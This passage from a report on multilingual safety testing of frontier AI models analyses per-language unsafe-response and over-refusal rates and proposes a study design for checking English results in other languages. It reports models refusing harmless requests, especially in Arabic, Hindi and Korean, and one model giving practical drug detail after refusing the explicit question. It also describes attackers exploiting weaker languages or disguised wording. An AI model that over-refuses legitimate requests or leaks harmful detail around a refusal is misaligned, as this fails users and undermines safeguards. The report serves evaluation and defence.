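Anthropic used to publish the figures that would settle this. Its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for each of the same seven languages. The tests covered 15 subjects, including biological, chemical and radiological weapons and powerful explosives, but the results for each language combine all 15. The table shows how often two of the models failed to respond safely to harmful requests, and how often Opus 4.6 refused harmless ones.

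| Language | Opus 4.6, unsafe responses (%) | Sonnet 4.5, unsafe responses (%) | Opus 4.6, harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 1.40 | 0.37 |
| Arabic | 0.13 | 1.81 | 1.09 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.36 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| French | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 2.08 | 1.06 |
| Korean | 0.28 | 2.91 | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 1.96 | 0.35 |

On the same test, English was the least safe language for Opus 4.6 and the safest for Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model from the same developer. English results therefore overstated the risk in the other languages for Opus 4.6 and understated it for Sonnet 4.5. A developer can't assume that a gap it measured in one model will persist in the next.

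The differences between languages for Opus 4.6 are small, and Anthropic published no margins of error for individual languages. Judging from the margin for all seven together, the margin for English would be about 0.2 percentage points. English is half a percentage point worse than Russian, the next worst, so that difference is probably real.

Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests most often in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and gave few unsafe responses in those languages. The closed models in *ROK-FORTRESS* showed a similar pattern in Korean.

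The breakdown by language also shows that, in English, Opus 4.6 responded to disguised harmful requests as safely as to the original ones. Because models were scoring almost perfectly on the original test, Anthropic built a harder one with 140,000 prompts, in which it disguised the intent of harmful requests and surrounded harmless ones with elaborate justifications. It ran this test only in English, and Opus 4.6 responded safely to 99.18 per cent of the harmful requests. Anthropic noted more failures than on the original test, but it was comparing this English score with an average of 99.64 per cent over seven languages. In English alone, Opus 4.6 had scored 99.11 per cent on the original test.

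Anthropic did take language into account for harmless requests. Opus 4.6 refused 0.04 per cent of them in a new, harder test, compared with 0.68 per cent in the original test. Anthropic thought this was probably because the new test was in English and left out explosives. The refusal rate for English requests in the original test was 0.37 per cent, so language alone could explain about half of the difference.

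Disguising the requests made a much larger difference to Sonnet 4.5. It refused 8.50 per cent of the harder harmless requests, up from 0.04 per cent of the original ones in English. In the original test, its refusal rates for harmless requests differed by no more than 0.1 points between languages. A model can therefore refuse plain harmless requests at almost the same rate in seven languages and still be very sensitive to wording. Anthropic ran the harder test only in English, so the card doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5 was equally sensitive in Hindi.

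Anthropic stopped publishing results by language at some point between February and September. In February, the average failure rate for Opus 4.6 was 0.36 per cent, so no language could have had a very high rate. In September, the corresponding rate for Fable 5.1 was 5.33 per cent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic updates the test and grades it strictly. But languages can differ more when the average failure rate is higher, so a breakdown would have been more useful in September.

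Anthropic explains the September result by subject but not by language. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit question and then give related practical detail. Readers can't tell whether the failures were spread evenly across languages.

### Two contrasting cases

xAI's card for Grok 4, from August 2025, reports tests of refusals in six languages. It is now of mainly historical interest, but it shows that a commercial developer was already able to test refusals in several languages and disclose that it had.

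In the contrasting Grok results from Zhang, Patel and colleagues and from Ma and colleagues, whether English or Chinese was safer depended on the kind of request. Two developers could both report testing Chinese after running very different tests, so a useful disclosure has to describe the kind of request as well as the languages.

Apertus 1.5's developers tested the model in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian before releasing it in October 2026. They also ran misuse scenarios on versions with refusals removed. Developers who run both kinds of test in the same languages can estimate capability and safeguards separately for each language.

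Testing a model without its refusals is particularly informative when the model is open. Anyone can download and retrain Apertus, so a technically skilled person determined to misuse it could build a version close to the one tested. A version of Claude without refusals, by contrast, is a worst case that Anthropic tries to keep out of users' hands.

The choice of languages is still narrow. German, French and Italian are Swiss national languages with plenty of digital text, and Serbian is the only one of the five that comes close to testing the model on a language with less. Testing in five languages before release is a good start, but it would not necessarily reveal weaknesses like the one Neuwinger and colleagues found by combining adversarial wording with local detail.

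### Reasons for limited disclosure

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything, the most serious of which is security. If a developer published a table showing that its biological weapons classifier misses 1 per cent of requests in English and 20 per cent in another language, misusers would learn which language to choose. It is sensible to withhold those figures until the developer has fixed the problem.

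This reason is much weaker for a list of the languages tested. Such a list might suggest which languages the developer has neglected, but misusers can already guess that Igbo receives less attention than French. A developer could also publish its lowest result without naming the language, for example by stating that its classifier caught at least 93 per cent of harmful requests in every language tested.

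Testing also takes money and experts' time. Anthropic may omit its most demanding tests, such as uplift trials, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it used only automated tests to assess the chemical and biological abilities of Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model. By the same reasoning, a developer might not repeat an expert exercise in Hindi for a model it already treats as past the threshold. That is a reasonable decision about capability, but it makes testing the model's safeguards in Hindi more important.

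Small samples are another reason. Anthropic's margin of error for Fable 5.1's average over seven languages, without added instructions, was 0.73 percentage points, but for a single language it would be nearly 2 points. Readers might mistake chance differences between languages for real ones, and journalists might rank languages by them. Publishing the margins with the results would reduce this risk, and Anthropic could run more prompts to get a clearer answer.

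None of these reasons applies to stating that a biology test was in English. Doing so would take almost no effort, help an attacker very little, and keep readers from assuming that the result covers every language in which the model is available.

Readers could not fully check a developer's conclusions even if they knew which language it tested in. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card, thezvi agrees that the new model falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed its mind. If the company makes the final decision by judgement, readers can't work out whether a somewhat higher or lower score in another language would have changed that decision. Disclosing the language would at least show them what evidence the judgement was based on.

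Outside rules could make it routine for developers to name the languages of their dangerous-capability tests. Such rules might include STREAM (a standard for reporting evaluations), the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This report leaves open whether any of them requires this disclosure. Anthropic could add the requirement to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which already covers the European code, without changing the tests.

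## How could an English result be checked in another language?

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of 7 July 2026 is the industry's fullest statement on this question. The Forum concedes that CBRN and cyber evaluations are "especially concentrated in English" and notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. These benchmarks tend to cover toxicity, hate speech and child safety, with little on weapons or hacking.

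The Forum thinks safeguards can weaken outside English but is unsure whether the fault lies in the model, the classifiers around it or both. Developers need to know which because the repairs differ. If a model has stopped refusing harmful requests in Telugu, the developer needs to improve its safety training in Telugu, but that training will not fix a classifier that misses those requests.

No developer can test 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests three tiers of coverage. The first would provide full capability for high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of threat actors, available resources, and variety of scripts and language families. The second would provide basic capability for additional languages, and the third a minimum "safety floor" for low-resource ones. The brief does not assign any language to a tier or define the floor, so a developer could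 claim to follow it after doing very little in a low-resource language such as Igbo.

The Forum also wants these evaluations to measure uplift as well as whether a model obeys its developer's policy, so each language needs its own baseline. The brief gives principles for a checking study but no complete design, so the design below is original to this report.

### Choosing the languages

A developer could start with four or five languages, chosen by resource level and by how likely it is that someone who would misuse the model works in that language. Governments may know more about that likelihood than developers do. A reasonable selection might include one language with a large scientific literature, such as Russian or Chinese, one with moderate resources, and two with few resources, at least one of which the developer's safety training probably left out.

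Testing only well-resourced languages can be seriously misleading. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 "decision models", which give a probability for each possible answer and which companies use to direct requests or block harmful ones. On matched questions, the models lost an average of 1.7 percentage points in German and 7.8 in Tamil. The choice of base model made little difference in German, but in Tamil the eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost 2.9 to 5.7. A developer that checked only German would have missed this difference. The result is also a reason to repeat the check whenever the base model changes.

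### Running the comparison

Testers first compare capability by giving a helpful-only model the same questions in English and in the other language, with the same tools, settings and number of attempts. A lower score in the other language should mainly reflect weaker capability or a faulty translation.

The testers then give the released product matched harmful requests and record whether the model refused or a classifier intervened. This record addresses the Forum's uncertainty about where failures occur. The testers also need harmless requests on the same subjects, like those in the Korean study by Lee and colleagues.

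Testers measure the baseline by having people who speak the language attempt the tasks without the model, using the search engines and websites they would normally use. Participants should be allowed to use ordinary translation software, because a real attacker could, and testers should record how well each participant reads English. A full trial is demanding. For example, the Amazon-led trial by Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, to get 527 usable participants. It also needed 67 specialists, who graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether a model had helped. A cheaper alternative would be to have a few dozen people answer the question set with local search tools. This would give only a rough baseline, but that is better than assuming the English one applies.

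Finally, bilingual experts grade a random sample of the written answers in both languages, without seeing the judge model's verdicts. A judge model that agrees with people in English may not do so in other languages. Lee and colleagues compared panels of judge models, and the panel that did best on the original English prompts had an F1 score of 0.88 on those prompts but 0.75 on prompts with both Korean language and a Korean setting. If a judge is wrong about a tenth of answers, a sample of 200 would measure its error rate to within about 4 percentage points. The testers could then tell whether the judge's mistakes were common enough to explain an apparent gap between languages.

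### How many questions each language needs

Suppose a model scores 80 per cent in English and the testers want to detect a drop to 75 per cent. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which works equally well for one model in two languages:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (E − L)²

σ² = E(1 − E) + L(1 − L) − 2ρ√[E(1 − E) × L(1 − L)]

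N is the number of questions per language, E is the English score, and L is the score in the other language. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 5-point drop. The correlation ρ measures how strongly getting a question right in one language is associated with getting it right in the other.

If the testers use different questions in each language, the results are unpaired and ρ is 0. Then σ² is 0.16 + 0.1875 = 0.3475, and each language needs about 1,091 questions. If they use the same questions, the results are paired, and ρ is usually positive because an unusually hard question tends to lower both scores. A positive ρ reduces the number of questions needed.

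| Design | Correlation (ρ) | Questions per language |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0 | 1,091 |
| Same questions | 0.3 | 765 |
| Same questions | 0.5 | 548 |
| Same questions | 0.7 | 330 |

With 548 paired questions and ρ = 0.5, the model would typically get about 62 questions right only in English and 35 right only in the other language. The test depends on the difference between those two numbers.

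A correlation of 0.5 is a plausible starting point. When Kotawala compared pairs of models on a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation slightly above 0.5. But those were different models working in one language, so testers should estimate the correlation (ρ) from a pilot. Kotawala also shows that several common statistical calculators give half the correct number of questions if the user multiplies their output by 1 − ρ, a mistake that would result in 273 questions in this example.

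Only some existing tests are large enough. Under the same assumptions, the *WMDP* biology set could reliably detect a drop of just over 3 points, and the smaller chemistry set a drop of about 6. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model, the margins of error are also larger for chemistry (more than 4 points) than for biology (around 2). *Cybench* has 40 agent tasks and, with one attempt at each, could reliably detect only a drop of about 20 points or more.

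Asking each question several times helps when there are few questions. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), the smallest difference that 198 questions can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points to 7.5 when each question is asked ten times instead of once. Repetition reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but it can't make up for a narrow choice of questions. Miller also warns that related questions provide less information than independent ones, so ten questions about one laboratory procedure should not count as ten independent pieces of evidence.

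The figure of 548 is for one comparison. If the testers compared five languages with English and wanted to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5 per cent, a simple correction would raise that figure to about 815 per language.

Failing to find a significant drop does not show that the languages are equal. With 548 paired questions, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. The testers could therefore rule out a true drop of 5 points if the model scored 1 point lower in the other language, but not if it scored 2 points lower.

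Safeguard tests need larger samples because failures should be rare. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent in the share of harmful requests that get through, testers would need about 2,300 requests per language if they used different requests in each. A smaller test can still put a useful upper limit on that share. If none of 300 randomly chosen requests gets through, the true rate for requests of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. That result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would hold against an attacker who keeps trying new approaches.

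### When translation changes the question

These calculations assume that a translated question is exactly as hard as the original, but it often isn't. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) associated translation errors with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points, after allowing for flaws in the original English questions and for whether models could answer those questions. One Danish translation changed a shorter stopping distance into a shorter stopping time. A similar error in a chemistry question could make the official answer wrong.

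*HealMed* (2026) compared machine translations of medical questions with expert-reviewed versions. Models' scores differed between the two by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. The drop in the worked example is about the same size, so in a study with 548 machine-translated questions, such a drop could easily reflect the quality of the translation rather than the model's ability.

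Machine translation can also hide a gap between English and other languages. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by people and by a language model. The models did better on the language model's version in all 23 combinations of test and language. In a reading test, they averaged 98.8 per cent in English, 97.7 per cent on the language model's translations and 94.1 per cent on the human ones. The gap was either 1.1 or 4.7 points, depending on the translation. Du and colleagues suggest that language models' translations stay closer to the English wording, which makes the questions easier for other models.

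They conclude, probably correctly, that such translations understate the gap. But human translations are not a perfect standard either. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) found that human translators had introduced errors into a widely used set of mathematics problems, and that these errors accounted for a significant share of the wrong answers. In one problem, "every second glass" became "each additional glass" in German, which changes the calculation.

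Translating each question back into English, as Lee and colleagues' contributors did, can catch mistakes like these. Automatic checking is less reliable. GPT-5.2, the best of the five automatic checkers that Thellmann and colleagues tested, found only 44 per cent of the errors that professional translators had marked.

Testers can also look for individual questions that are unexpectedly hard or easy in a particular language. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran over 100 small models on translated mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Agreement between languages on the questions' order of difficulty was 0.65 for science and medicine and 0.56 for other subjects, where 1 means the order is the same in every language. The researchers used the most stable quarter of the questions to put the languages on a common scale, then flagged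 any other question that was still unexpectedly hard or easy. Testers could do this for biology and chemistry, but they would need results from many models, which are difficult to get when the questions are secret. They should also have an expert examine the flagged questions before removing any, because a question may be harder in Swahili for the reason the study is trying to detect.

A better design would start with questions in both languages. The Forum favours tests that native speakers write from scratch, since translated ones can miss harms with no English equivalent. Testers could write half the questions in English and half in the other language, then translate each half. If the model is truly 5 points worse in the other language and translation in either direction lowers scores by 3 points, the questions from English would show a gap of 8 points and those from the other language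 a gap of 2. The average would be the true gap of 5. Real translation losses won't cancel exactly, but a large difference between the two gaps would show that the questions' original language affects the result.

### Experts, export rules and leaks

These checks need reviewers who know the language well enough to notice an odd phrase and the science well enough to notice a wrong reagent, and such people are scarce. The Forum says that native fluency is "necessary but not sufficient" and calls for investment in training more people with both skills. Until there are more of them, a fluent speaker and a specialist could review questions together. That would be slower, and the specialist would have to rely on the speaker's account of the answer.

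The Forum warns that two sets of US export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and the Export Administration Regulations, may further restrict who can see the questions and in which country. A developer may therefore be legally unable to show a Russian or Chinese test to the person best suited to review it. Public questions pose less of a problem. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) reports removing questions that experts considered sensitive, having two more experts check each biology and chemistry question, and taking legal advice on export controls before publication. But removing the sensitive questions also removed some of the content most useful for testing dangerous knowledge.

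Every translator, online translation service and grading platform also adds a chance that questions will leak. A leaked question could help an attacker if it contained technical detail. It could also spoil the test, because a later model might learn the answer in training. The Forum notes that such contamination is harder to detect across languages.

Running a translation model on the developer's own secure computers would avoid sending questions outside, but this kind of translation made questions easier in Du and colleagues' experiment. A sensible compromise would be to have the secure model draft the translation and a few vetted bilingual experts rewrite it. The Forum suggests that government AI safety institutes could find native-speaking experts and provide secure facilities, which would be particularly useful to developers with no staff in the country.

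### Is full multilingual testing worth the cost?

There is a good case against repeating every test in every language. If a helpful-only model's English score already triggers the strictest safeguards for a product offered to everyone, no score in Hindi can change that decision, even if the model is more capable in Hindi. Running the Hindi test anyway could take months of scarce expert time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that relying on human specialists made even their single study costly and hard to expand.

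This argument is persuasive for capability tests, but it assumes that the strictest safeguards work in Hindi. The decision models in Du and colleagues' study show how a safeguard could fail without anyone noticing. A classifier usually acts when its confidence passes a set level. When the researchers chose that level so that 95 per cent of the accepted answers were correct in English, only 90 per cent were correct in Tamil, doubling the error rate. The models' accuracy fell further in Tamil than their confidence did. These were general-purpose models, so the figures do not measure any developer's CBRN classifier, but they show why a confidence level chosen in English needs checking in other languages.

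The check can require fairly little labelled data. With 200 labelled examples in each language, Du and colleagues chose new confidence levels that brought accuracy back to 94.7 per cent on average, but the models could then decide fewer cases on their own. With confidence levels set to restore 95 per cent accuracy, they decided 85 per cent of cases in English and 60 per cent in Tamil. A safety classifier adjusted in this way might send more cases to human review or block more legitimate questions from Tamil speakers.

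Testing safeguards also requires less work from experts than testing capability. If a specialist has already judged a request harmful in English, a careful translation is normally harmful too, and a tester can see whether the product blocked it. Testers need experts mainly to assess answers that the product doesn't block. A developer could therefore test safeguards in dozens of languages and reserve the full comparison, with local baselines and expert grading, for a few.

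The cost argument is weaker if the model has not reached the developer's higher threshold in English, as with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and CB-2. A higher score in another language could still change the decision, so a small capability check would be worth paying for.
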